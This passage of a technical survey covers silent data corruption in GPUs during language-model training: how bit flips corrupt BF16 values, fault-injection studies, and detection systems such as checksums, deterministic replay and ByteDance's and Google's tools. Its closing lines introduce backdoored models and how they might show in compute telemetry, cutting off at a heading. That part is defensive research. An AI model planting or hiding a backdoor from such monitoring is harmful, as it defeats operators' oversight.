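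Instruction-level injection uses a tool that flips bits in the data of a single instruction, such as one step of a matrix multiplication, while the program runs on a real GPU. This is fast enough for a language model, but the researchers have to decide which bits to flip. The easiest method is to have the training program change a finished result, such as the output of a layer. This ignores how the GPU produced the result, so the researchers also have to guess how many values a real fault would affect.

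### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

BF16, or bfloat16, the usual format for training language models, uses one of its 16 bits for the sign, eight for an exponent *E* and seven for a fraction *F*. For ordinary values,

value = ± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128)

Consider a gradient of about 0.00000143, stored with *E* = 107 (01101011 in binary) and *F* = 64 (1000000). The effect of one flipped bit depends on its position:

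| Flipped bit | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.00000144 | 0.5% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.00000095 | One third smaller |
| Exponent bit worth 16, from 0 to 1 | 0.094 | 65,536 times larger |
| Exponent bit worth 32, from 1 to 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.3 billion times smaller |
| Highest exponent bit, from 0 to 1 | 4.9 × 10³² | 3.4 × 10³⁸ times larger |

Flipping a fraction bit has an effect similar to a rounding error. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number to almost zero, which rarely matters for one gradient among billions. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 is dangerous because it makes the number larger. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, so flipping it in a typical gradient is disastrous.

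### What a broken circuit does to the results

Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU with only two of its compute units, modeling each logic gate, to find out which errors real circuits produce. They injected "stuck-at" faults, in which one point in the circuit permanently carries a 0 or a 1. For each fault, they ran small test programs and compared the final contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The 63 programs took more than three million simulator hours in total.

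About 25,000 of the simulated faults silently corrupted the output, while 28,000 hung the program or triggered an error report. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

- 50.7% had become zero.
- 48.3% were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers.
- 1.0% were infinite or NaN.

Fewer than 40% of the wrong but ordinary numbers had a single flipped bit. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits, which Tung and colleagues attribute to simpler exponent circuits. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory, similar to the runs of four wrong values that Lei and colleagues found on a real defective GPU. Flipping one random bit in one random number therefore fails to reproduce many of the errors that a broken circuit causes.

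Many programs check for NaN and infinity. Such checks could catch a considerably larger share of silent faults than Tung and colleagues suggest, because the 1% is a share of wrong values rather than of faults. An average silent case contained about 24,000 wrong values, and one NaN among them could be enough to raise an alarm.

The setup may have caused some of the zeros. The output memory contained zeros from the start, so wherever a fault prevented a calculation from running, the zero remained. During training, that memory might contain old results instead.

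### Lasting faults over 7,664 training runs

Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, including which values changed and which bits flipped. They then trained small GPT-2 models with 124 million or 355 million weights on 16 real H100s and reproduced the patterns that had escaped the chip's own checks. In each run, they treated one GPU as defective and corrupted a fixed share of its steps after a chosen point. The share ranged from 0.1% to 100% across runs.

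They judged each model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A change of more than 1% counted as real, because fault-free runs varied by up to 1%. The smaller model's results depended strongly on the number format:

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
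| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the models from FP8 runs that finished were as good as normal. But FP8 runs crashed most often. Of the runs that a fault affected, about 40% finished without a crash in FP16, 19% in BF16 and 1% in FP8. Frequent crashes may suit an operator looking for a defective GPU, since a crash is visible.

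Checking for an invalid loss (NaN or infinite) would have exposed many of the runs that finished. In FP16, 14.6% of all runs had an invalid loss at some point, and about 60% of these still finished, but with a worse model. The perplexity changed without the loss ever becoming invalid in only about 2% of all runs.

The loss followed four patterns:

| Pattern | Training loss | Invalid values |
|---|---|---|
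| Spike and recover | Isolated spikes, then back to normal | Occasional |
| Spike and degrade | Rises and does not recover | Frequent |
| Silent degradation | Settles above its normal level | Few or none |
| Gradual drift | Looks normal | None |

An operator could easily overlook silent degradation, because a large training run has no fault-free copy for comparison. Gradual drift is even harder to notice, because the loss stays normal while the weights move steadily away from those of the fault-free model. In the larger model, even runs with gradual drift or a full recovery scored lower on two language tests. But a small drop is weak evidence of damage, because changing the order of the training data can also change test scores.

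Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, which worsened only when faults affected at least 5% of steps. Even when the GPU corrupted every step in FP16, median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 in normal training. But the worst 5% of those runs ended with a perplexity of 192 or higher. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began later.

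The effect also depended on which data was corrupted. In the worst conditions, errors in layer outputs, or in the gradients passed back from layer to layer, crashed about 60% of runs. Errors in the weight gradients were mostly harmless, partly because the program averaged the faulty gradients with those from 15 healthy GPUs.

### Spikes, invalid values and lasting divergence

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao of TU Berlin injected faults into single instructions. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights in BF16 on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. Their tool flipped a bit in the input of a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it immediately afterwards, so only that calculation was wrong. They fixed the random choices in training so that any difference from the fault-free run came from the fault.

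The first experiment tested every bit position in the 60-million-weight model. Flipping some of the middle exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping any of the top three produced NaN. Flipping bits outside the exponent, including the sign bit, had no measurable effect.

The experiments also compared faults in the forward pass with faults in the backward pass. Forward faults sometimes caused a small spike in the loss that disappeared by the next step. One type of forward fault produced attention scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰, a much clearer sign of corruption than the loss spike because these scores normally change smoothly. Backward faults could raise the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Almost all the lasting increases in loss came from backward faults, but the weights diverged from those of the fault-free model in every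 case.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tyagi and colleagues, who found that errors in layer outputs were among the most harmful. The difference may come from the size of the faults, because Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted only a small part of each calculation. They also used a single GPU, so there were no correct gradients from other GPUs to dilute a wrong one.

Training programs usually limit the gradient norm, in this case to 1. If the norm is 200, the program divides every gradient value by 200. This "clipping" prevented the worst damage, but it fails if a fault makes the norm infinite. The program then divides by infinity, all gradients become zero and the whole batch is wasted. A norm of 10¹⁹ is almost as bad, because the correct values shrink to nearly zero while the wrong one dominates the update. In a large cluster, one GPU could spoil a step for thousands of others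 in this way, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports experiments on real hardware that corrupts data. Limiting each gradient value separately, with a suitable limit, reduced the loss of performance, but it did not prevent NaN and could make training worse on healthy hardware.

### Detecting a suspicious update

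Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector from two of these signals, the size of the weight update and the gradient norm. In each training step, it works as follows:

1. The program calculates the typical size of the update for each group of weights and keeps the largest, *R*.
2. It measures how much *R* has changed since the previous step, Δ*R*.
3. It measures how much the gradient norm has risen before clipping, Δ*G*. If the norm has fallen, Δ*G* is zero.
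4. It raises an alarm if the gradient norm is infinite or NaN, or if Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α*√Δ*G*). Here *μ* is the average Δ*R* during the early "warm-up" phase of training, and *α* sets the sensitivity.
5. After an alarm, it repeats the step from the same state with the same data. If the result differs, the first one was probably corrupt, and training continues with the new one.

The researchers set *α* to 0.05. If the gradient norm rises by 100, the detector reacts when the update size changes by more than twice the usual amount. If the norm rises by only 1, the change has to be 20 times the usual amount.

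The experiments injected a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, to test the detector. After 10,000 steps, the model with 1.3 billion weights had a loss of 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults but no detector, and 3.26 with both faults and the detector. The smaller models also recovered fully. Without the detector, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs.

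The test favored the detector, however, because the researchers chose faults in the two backward calculations where the damage was greatest and switched the fault off while the program repeated the step. A real defect might make the same error again, and the two results would then agree. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the results to differ in most cases, because the GPU does not schedule work the same way each time.

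The detector also can't detect faults that lower the gradient norm or leave it unchanged, because Δ*G* in the formula is then zero and no change in *R* is large enough to raise an alarm. A fault that turns gradients into zeros usually lowers the norm, and zeros were the most common error in the circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues.

Small errors are also hard to detect. On the real defective machines that Ma and colleagues studied, the gradient error was at most 5.1% of the norm, so it could raise a normal norm of 2 by at most about 0.1. The update size would then have to change by 63 times the usual amount to trigger an alarm, unless the norm also rose for other reasons.

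Missing such errors may be acceptable if the aim is only to protect the model, since many of them do little harm. Missing them matters more to an operator who wants to find the defective GPU before it makes a serious error.

### Looking inside the layers

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signals closer to the fault. They altered finished results by flipping four random bits in each chosen value. In two small models, the faults that caused the largest spikes in the loss often did not do the most lasting damage.

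In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another, did the most lasting damage. These errors barely changed the loss at first. Errors in most other parts of a layer caused larger spikes in the loss, which faded as training continued. An operator who watched only for spikes would therefore tend to miss the more harmful errors.

TrainSDC treats these cases differently:

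1. It calculates the queries and keys twice in every layer and reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint. If the fingerprints differ, it raises an alarm.
2. In four layers, it measures how much each of the layer's two main parts changes the overall size of the data. It compares each GPU with the median of the others, which have the same weights but process different text. If one GPU deviates far more than usual, it raises an alarm.
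3. After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step before it updates the weights.
4. For the backward pass, TrainSDC has no alarm of its own. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which makes all gradients larger by the same factor, and divides them by 2¹⁵ again before the update.

The multiplication changes which exponent bits are 0. In the earlier example, the gradient was 0.00000143, and flipping the exponent bit worth 16 made it 65,536 times larger. After the multiplication, that bit is 1, so flipping it makes the number 65,536 times smaller. But the highest exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it is just as dangerous as before.

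Xia and colleagues tested the detector on six A100 GPUs with two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from scratch. Its recall for forward faults depended on how many values each fault corrupted:

| Corrupted values per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 of 403 (43%) | 165 of 403 (41%) |
| 1,000 | 338 of 403 (84%) | 279 of 403 (69%) |
| 100,000 | 348 of 403 (86%) | 316 of 403 (78%) |

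TrainSDC caught every error in the queries and keys. Of the 797 faults it missed, 231 affected the attention scores or the attention weights calculated from them. It missed as many of these when they corrupted 100,000 values as when they corrupted ten. These faults presumably change which tokens influence one another without much changing the overall magnitude of the values. The detector also missed many small errors elsewhere in the layer.

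In fault-free training, TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps, or 0.06%. With only one alarm, the rate is uncertain and could be as high as 0.3%. Larger clusters would have more false alarms, because the detector compares every GPU with the others. If the rate per GPU stayed the same, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one false alarm per step and would repeat most of its steps, so the operator would need a higher threshold. In a smaller test, raising the threshold by a further 20% did not reduce recall.

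### Loss spikes and invalid values put to the test

Xia and colleagues also compared TrainSDC with simpler checks and with the TU Berlin detector. For Llama 3.2-1B, they measured how far the final loss was from that of a fault-free run:

| Protection | 10 values per fault | 100,000 values per fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0172 | Invalid |
| Check for loss spikes | +0.0172 | +0.115 |
| Check for NaN and infinity | +0.0172 | +0.118 |
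| TU Berlin detector | +0.0108 | +0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | −0.00004 | +0.0006 |

The two simplest checks prevented training from collapsing when faults were large, but had no measurable effect on small ones. The TU Berlin detector removed about a third of the damage from small faults and most of the damage from large ones. In this test, the detector slowed training by 12% and TrainSDC slowed it by less than 2%. Altenbernd and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1% for the TU Berlin detector.

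TrainSDC's good result for small faults comes mostly from multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵, which does not detect faults. With this multiplication alone, the final loss was only 0.0003 too high, compared with 0.0169 with only the check on queries and keys and 0.0144 with only the comparison between GPUs. A system can therefore protect a model well and still fail to report most of the faults in a GPU. For large faults, the multiplication alone was not enough, and training produced infinite values.

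The comparison probably favors TrainSDC, because its developers chose the faults. They injected about one fault per training step, compared with one per 100 steps in the TU Berlin test. At that rate, a detector that looks for changes from one step to the next may rarely have a normal step to compare with.

### Repeating suspicious steps in production

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the use of this kind of replay in a real training run, on Google's own TPUs rather than GPUs. The training program immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of an error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays revealed real hardware corruption.

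A precision of 6% is acceptable for triggering a replay, which takes only one training step and provides the evidence needed to act on the alarm. It would be far too low for removing machines without a replay. Google says it could identify a faulty chip within a few minutes, whereas in earlier large runs this could take many hours. The recall is unknown because corruption that did not affect the measurements never triggered a replay.

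Replay requires a healthy chip to produce exactly the same result twice. On GPUs, engineers therefore have to keep the order of additions fixed or tolerate small differences, and that tolerance could hide small errors.

### How far the results apply to real GPUs

The largest model in the four fault-injection studies had 1.3 billion weights, about 1/300 of Llama 3's 405 billion. The TU Berlin runs lasted at most 10,000 steps, and the TrainSDC test about 800. Damage that builds up over months could look different from the damage in these short runs. Larger clusters dilute one GPU's error more, but they contain more GPUs that could fail.

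The injected faults were also much more frequent than real ones. Even the lowest rate Tyagi and colleagues used was one corrupted step in 1,000, while some defective GPUs at ByteDance made one error in 100 million replays. The high rates let researchers study many faults quickly, but probably exaggerate the damage from a typical defective GPU.

It is less clear how closely the injected errors resemble real ones. Random bit flips don't reproduce the regular patterns that Tung and colleagues found. The circuit simulations are more realistic, but a stuck-at fault is always present, whereas a worn circuit may fail only when it is hot or its voltage is low. Zheng and colleagues also found that some real defects depend on the numbers in the calculation. Tyagi and colleagues imitated such occasional faults by choosing the affected steps at random, so their experiments can't show whether real errors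 cluster under heavy load.

Injecting a bit flip also leaves the GPU healthy, so its temperature, power draw and error counters show no sign of a defect. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest using temperature, utilization and power readings to adjust their detector's sensitivity. Researchers would need defective GPUs to test whether this helps.

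## Checking the computation during production training

Telemetry and error counters don't reliably expose a GPU that computes wrong results, so operators have to check the results directly. The simplest way is to take the GPU out of use and run calculations with known answers on it. Other methods check the training job's calculations, either as they happen or by repeating them.

### What vendor diagnostics miss

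GPU vendors supply test programs for this purpose, such as NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). Three teams working with ByteDance have published very different figures for the share of defective GPUs that such tests catch. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 70% for EUD. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, and Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight.

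| Study | Test | Share of defective GPUs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's EUD | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X | 37.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% |
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostics | 25% (2 of 8) |

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the teams tested different groups of GPUs. The eight GPUs had all passed strict stress tests before ByteDance admitted them to the training cluster, so the defective GPUs that were easiest to detect had already been removed. Suppose a cluster has 100 defective GPUs and the diagnostics catch 70 of them before training. A second round of the same test would catch about 21 of the remaining 30 if they had escaped by chance, but almost none if the test never runs the calculations that fail on those GPUs. Two out of eight is closer to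 the second case, although with so few GPUs the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

The GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study probably had a weaker form of the same bias, since more than half of the 23 they examined in detail were found during training jobs. Their "more than 60%" fits the result for PEPPA-X, the best of the three tests, which missed 62.5% even though it searches for inputs that are especially likely to expose errors. Wan and colleagues do not describe the GPUs behind their 70%, and those GPUs may have had more obvious faults.

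If a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has ten defective ones, a first screening with 70% recall misses three, and these are probably the hardest to catch with the same test. Diagnostics also take several hours per GPU, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind a single fault. In another case, EUD itself removed a setting that had fixed the GPUs' clock frequency, and the GPUs slowed down.

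### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which a program can check without repeating it. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Since the grouping of a matrix product does not affect its result,

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

On the left, the program multiplies *A* by *B* and then adds up the rows of the product. On the right, it first adds up the rows of *B* and then multiplies *A* by that single column. Take two small matrices, written row by row:

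*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

- **Left side:** *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its rows add up to 41 and 93.
- **Right side:** The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by this column gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose a faulty GPU returns 58 instead of 50. The second row of the product then adds up to 101, but the right side still gives 93, so that row contains an error of 8. The same check on columns shows that the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the wrong entry is in the second row and second column.

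A row check alone can miss errors that cancel. If the GPU also returned 35 instead of 43, the second row would again add up to 93. The column check would still reveal both errors.

The check takes little compute because computing the right side doesn't require multiplying two full matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while computing *A*(*B***1**) takes about 17 million, plus some additions.

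### Rounding errors and false alarms

With whole numbers, the two sides are exactly equal. Training mostly uses BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, so the sides differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. The operator has to choose a threshold for the difference, and raising it reduces false alarms from rounding but lets more real errors through.

A row might contain 4,096 results, some positive and some negative, with magnitudes between 16 and 32. BF16 numbers in that range are 0.125 apart, so rounding shifts each result by up to 0.0625. These shifts partly cancel, but the sum of the row is still typically off by about 2.3. An error of 1 in a single result would be too small to distinguish from this rounding error.

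The textbook formula for the threshold doesn't help in BF16. It multiplies the number of products in each sum by the relative rounding error of the number format, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16 (Khosla, 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*).

Khosla therefore measured the differences in 20,000 multiplications on a healthy NVIDIA T4 and used them to set a threshold that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished BF16 results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (76%), but none of 600 cases where the lowest fraction bits were flipped.

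Real defects can be even harder to catch. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried an FP32 checksum on their 15 defective machines and missed the corruption on 14 of them, because the errors were so small relative to the matrices that they looked like rounding error. In BF16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

One false alarm per million multiplications can also mean frequent false alarms on a large cluster. If each of 10,000 GPUs performed 1,000 checked multiplications a second, the cluster would have ten false alarms every second.

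A program can reduce the noise by computing the checksum before the result is rounded to BF16. This is possible because tensor cores multiply BF16 numbers but typically add the products in FP32, and the result is rounded only at the end. In the example above, the noise would fall from about 2.3 to roughly a hundredth or less, so an error of 1 would stand out.

Lei and colleagues tested this by injecting errors as large as the typical rounding difference in FP32. The FP32 checksum caught 98% of them. The BF16 checksum caught none, and it was reliable only for errors about 10,000 times larger. However, a checksum formed before the final rounding can't detect errors that occur during that rounding or when the GPU stores the result.

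### Sensing and delayed verification in ByteDance's AEGIS

ByteDance's AEGIS uses these FP32 checksums to look for silent corruption while a model trains. A check that needs little compute runs immediately after a calculation, and a check that needs more compute follows only if the first result looks suspicious.

When a checksum difference exceeds the threshold, the program saves the row with the largest difference and the input needed to recompute it. It repeats the calculation during the short periods when GPUs are regularly idle, waiting for data from other pipeline stages, and reserves a little time at the end of each step for any remaining checks. It reports corruption only if the new result differs from the saved one in at least one bit. As long as the software is deterministic, meaning that it always performs the same operations in the same order, rounding is identical both times,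 so it can trigger an unnecessary repeat but not a false report.

The threshold also adapts to the job. For example, it can double after a suspicious result and halve again after a period without one. This limits the number of repeats, but a smaller error soon after the first could go unchecked.

Attention has a built-in checksum because each token's attention weights add up to 1. The backward pass uses these weights to distribute the gradients among the tokens, so the total must stay the same. If two tokens start with gradients of 8 and 4, the distributed gradients must add up to 12. If a fault changes one of the first token's weights from 0.25 to 0.5, that token's weights add up to 1.25, and the total becomes 8 × 1.25 + 4 = 14.

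A second kind of check uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. ByteDance's AEGIS computes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two. It checks only the last result in a chain of calculations, because an error earlier in the chain should change that result too. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) also uses this repetition to check training without doing all the work twice.

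Repeating a computation on the same GPU can miss an error that occurs identically both times, as can the TU Berlin detector. Lei and colleagues report that all the corruption they observed was irregular, but that may be partly because a GPU that is always wrong in the same way would pass the comparison.

### 18 incidents in 35 million GPU hours

ByteDance used the system in production for 35 million GPU hours. It identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss.

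Comparing repeated calculations revealed 12 of the incidents, and checksums and the warnings based on them revealed the other six. These counts don't measure how well each method finds a given fault, because the comparisons covered more types of calculation and ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations to save time. In separate tests by Lei and colleagues, the system slowed training by about 1.6% on average with row checksums alone, which did not fully cover the multiplications that compute weight gradients. Adding column checksums extended coverage to every type of matrix multiplication and increased the slowdown to 2.35%.

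They also measured recall on the eight machines that had passed the earlier screening. Each machine ran the training task ten times:

| Method | Machines detected |
|---|---|
| Vendor's diagnostics | 2 of 8 |
| All methods in ByteDance's AEGIS combined | 8 of 8 |
| Any one of those methods alone | Fewer than 8 |

The perfect score comes from only eight machines, so it is consistent with a true recall as low as 63%. The test was also easier than finding unknown faults, because all eight machines had already shown silent corruption and the system itself had first detected at least some of them.

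In production, the system missed one GPU now known to be faulty, which corrupted data outside the main transformer layers, where the system does no checks. The system found the other 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs, or 93%. The true recall may be lower, because some defects may remain undiscovered. Lei and colleagues looked for missed defects by analyzing unexpected job failures and by periodically running whole training tasks twice, and found no others.

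The system also issues warnings that it can't confirm by repeating a calculation. It compares the checksum differences of data-parallel replicas and flags a GPU whose difference is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile of the group. There were 21 such warnings:

- Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults.
- Six came from a single GPU over the course of a month, but offline diagnostics could not reproduce a fault.
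- Three came from different GPUs during the warm-up phase of training, when unusual values are common.
- One has no published explanation.

The precision of these warnings was 52% if that single GPU was healthy and 81% if it was defective. Lei and colleagues consider the GPU highly suspicious. Repeated warnings about one GPU are more worrying than scattered ones, but something unusual about that GPU's share of the work could also cause them.

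A confirmed mismatch can come from a software bug rather than bad hardware. In one case, a bug in the training software made a calculation write outside its assigned memory, which changed the repeated result. Engineers therefore have to reproduce the error on the suspect GPU before they conclude that it is faulty.

### How often this would happen on 10,000 GPUs

These figures give a rough rate for a large cluster:

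35,000,000 GPU hours / 18 incidents ≈ 1.94 million GPU hours per incident

1.94 million GPU hours / 10,000 GPUs ≈ 194 hours ≈ 8 days

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would thus have about one detected incident every eight days. Some GPUs had more than one incident, so a new faulty GPU would turn up about every 11 days.

The calculation assumes that the GPUs, their screening and their workload resemble ByteDance's, that all 10,000 train continuously, and that the rate is constant. It counts only detected incidents, so the true interval could be shorter. If incidents are independent, chance alone gives a range of about 5 to 14 days. Repeated incidents on one GPU are not independent, so they widen the range.

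The rate may also fall as operators remove faulty GPUs. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues see this as evidence that removal works. That is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

Other companies' figures are of the same order. According to Zheng and colleagues, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed roughly 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption. That is about one case every eight days, or one every 13 days when scaled to 10,000 GPUs, counting only cases that interrupted the job. Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), although it used its own TPUs in a cluster of a different size.

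### Finding the defective GPU with SDCHunter

SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues built for ByteDance, starts only after a suspicious event, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash. It then repeats part of the job to find the GPU responsible. Because it compares GPUs with one another, it can also find a GPU that makes the same mistake every time.

The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce identical results, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a GPU has to add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16, where the next representable number after 256 is 258. If it starts with 256 + 1, the result rounds back to 256, and adding the second 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two ones first, the total is 258. GPUs normally add numbers in an order chosen for speed, and that order can change when a network connection fails.

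ByteDance therefore fixes the random numbers, the order of calculations on each GPU and the pattern of communication between GPUs during normal training, so that a later replay matches the original run. The effect on training speed was less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. Deterministic training can also help auditors check for tampering by letting them repeat part of a run themselves.

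SDCHunter finds the GPU in four steps:

1. It loads the latest checkpoint, divides the data-parallel replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same data. With eight replicas, the first and fifth process the same batch, as do the second and sixth, and so on.
2. It compares fingerprints of the data that passes between pipeline stages. If the third and seventh replicas disagree, one of them contains a defective GPU. A further replay on spare, healthy machines shows which.
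3. It removes the suspicious replica's machines, and the job resumes on the others.
4. On the removed machines, it repeats the faulty step and compares the results with those of a healthy group, layer by layer. The first difference identifies the calculation that went wrong and the GPU that performed it.

The job can resume within an hour, and finding the exact GPU takes less than another hour, without holding up the job. Zheng and colleagues tried several levels of detail for the fingerprints:

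| Where the program checks results | Extra time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% | Nothing |
| Communication between GPUs | 4.3% | 5.65% | GPU |
| Every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | GPU, and partly the calculation |
| Every calculation | 683.9% | 73.8% | GPU, calculation and wrong data |

Coverage here presumably means the share of intermediate results that the program checks directly. Low coverage can be enough to find the faulty GPU, because an error inside a layer usually changes the data that the GPU later sends to others. Checking every calculation makes a replay almost eight times as long, so SDCHunter does detailed checks only on a small group.

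Detailed checks can also hide the fault. They add work between the normal calculations, which changes the timing and probably the electrical load on the circuits, so a defect that appears only under certain conditions may not appear during the check. This may be why two of ByteDance's defective GPUs made fewer errors under detailed monitoring. A clean result under heavy monitoring is therefore weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. ByteDance's monitoring also produced NaN values that had not occurred in the original run.

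SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs in production by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it caught all confirmed cases, but engineers can confirm that a GPU is defective only if they reproduce its errors. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues injected a known number of faults. SDCHunter caught 91% of them, on average three steps after the fault. Monitoring the loss caught 16%, after 127 steps on average.

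### How many replays a rare fault needs

Suppose a fault appears with probability *p* each time a program repeats the same work. The chance that it stays hidden in all of *n* independent replays is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

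| Chance of an error per replay | Replays needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |

The last row shows the lowest rate that Zheng and colleagues report for a confirmed GPU. If each replay took one second, 300 million replays would take nine and a half years. They estimate that even at *p* = 0.01%, diagnosing one GPU by conventional replay would take almost three times as much computation as training the whole model.

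SDCHunter's first stage repeats fewer than 100 training steps. By the formula, 100 steps would reveal an error that appears in 1% of steps 63% of the time, but would reveal one that appears in 0.01% of steps only 1% of the time. Diagnosing the rarest faults quickly would therefore take either a lot of luck or a higher error rate under the exact conditions of the replay. Zheng and colleagues argue that the rate is higher under those conditions, which is why they repeat the original work instead of running a general stress test. It is still hard to see how SDCHunter could quickly find a GPU that fails once in 100 million replays, unless the published rates come from later tests under different conditions.

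The same calculation applies when a test finds no errors. After 1,000 error-free replays, a fault that appears in more than about 0.3% of replays is unlikely, but rarer faults remain possible. This conclusion is weaker if errors come in bursts, because the replays are then not independent. Error-free replays are therefore stronger evidence when they are spread over a month than when they all run within an hour.

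### ByteRobust, OpGuard and Google's TPUs

ByteRobust, described by Wan and colleagues, manages ByteDance's training jobs and uses replay mainly as a last resort. When the loss becomes NaN, it first runs standard GPU and network tests. Each machine then trains a small reference model for one step on fixed data, and the results must match bit for bit. If no machine fails, ByteRobust restarts the job and then tries an earlier version of the code. It uses replay to search for the faulty machine only if the problem persists.

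This search groups the machines in two ways. With 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, the first replay uses six groups of consecutive machines, such as 0–3 and 4–7. The second puts every sixth machine in the same group, such as 1, 7, 13 and 19. If the group 12–15 fails in the first replay and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine is number 13, the only one in both groups.

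Two replays are enough only if a single machine is faulty and its fault appears both times. If the fault has a 50% chance of appearing in each replay, the search works 25% of the time. Across 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures required this procedure. Resolving a NaN loss took 71 minutes on average, far longer than any other type of incident that Wan and colleagues timed.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records fingerprints in two training runs and finds the first point where they differ. ByteDance uses it mainly to find software bugs, but a lighter version checks communication between GPUs continuously for silent corruption and slows training by about 1% at most. It found 21 defective machines, all of which had passed the vendor's checks. These machines may overlap with the GPUs that ByteDance's AEGIS and SDCHunter identified, so the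 counts can't be added together.

OpGuard also gives two examples of a replay hiding the problem. A more intrusive recording method, which added points where work paused until earlier operations had finished, made four of 20 production failures impossible to reproduce. In another case, a job failed on 1,024 machines but not when replayed on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

Google has used deterministic replay since its first Gemini models, along with programs that scan idle machines for silent corruption. Google's replay figures for the training of Gemini 2.5 imply confirmed corruption in about one of every 6,700 steps.

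Google's newer Ironwood chip does some of this checking in hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a checking unit that repeats randomly chosen vector calculations when the chip has idle capacity. It moves work from odd-numbered lanes, the parallel paths of the vector unit, to even-numbered ones, so it can catch a lane that always makes the same mistake. Repeating the work on the same lane would only reproduce the mistake. The checking unit doesn't slow the chip, and it has found defective chips in production that all other screening had missed. It covers only vector calculations, so the matrix units, which do most of the computation in training, rely on a separate built-in self-test.

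## What a backdoor changes in the computation

Replays and checksums find calculations that went wrong, but GPUs running a backdoored model calculate correctly. Any trace in the telemetry must come from a change in the computation or in the power it uses, and the size of that change depends on what the attacker altered.

### Five kinds of backdoor

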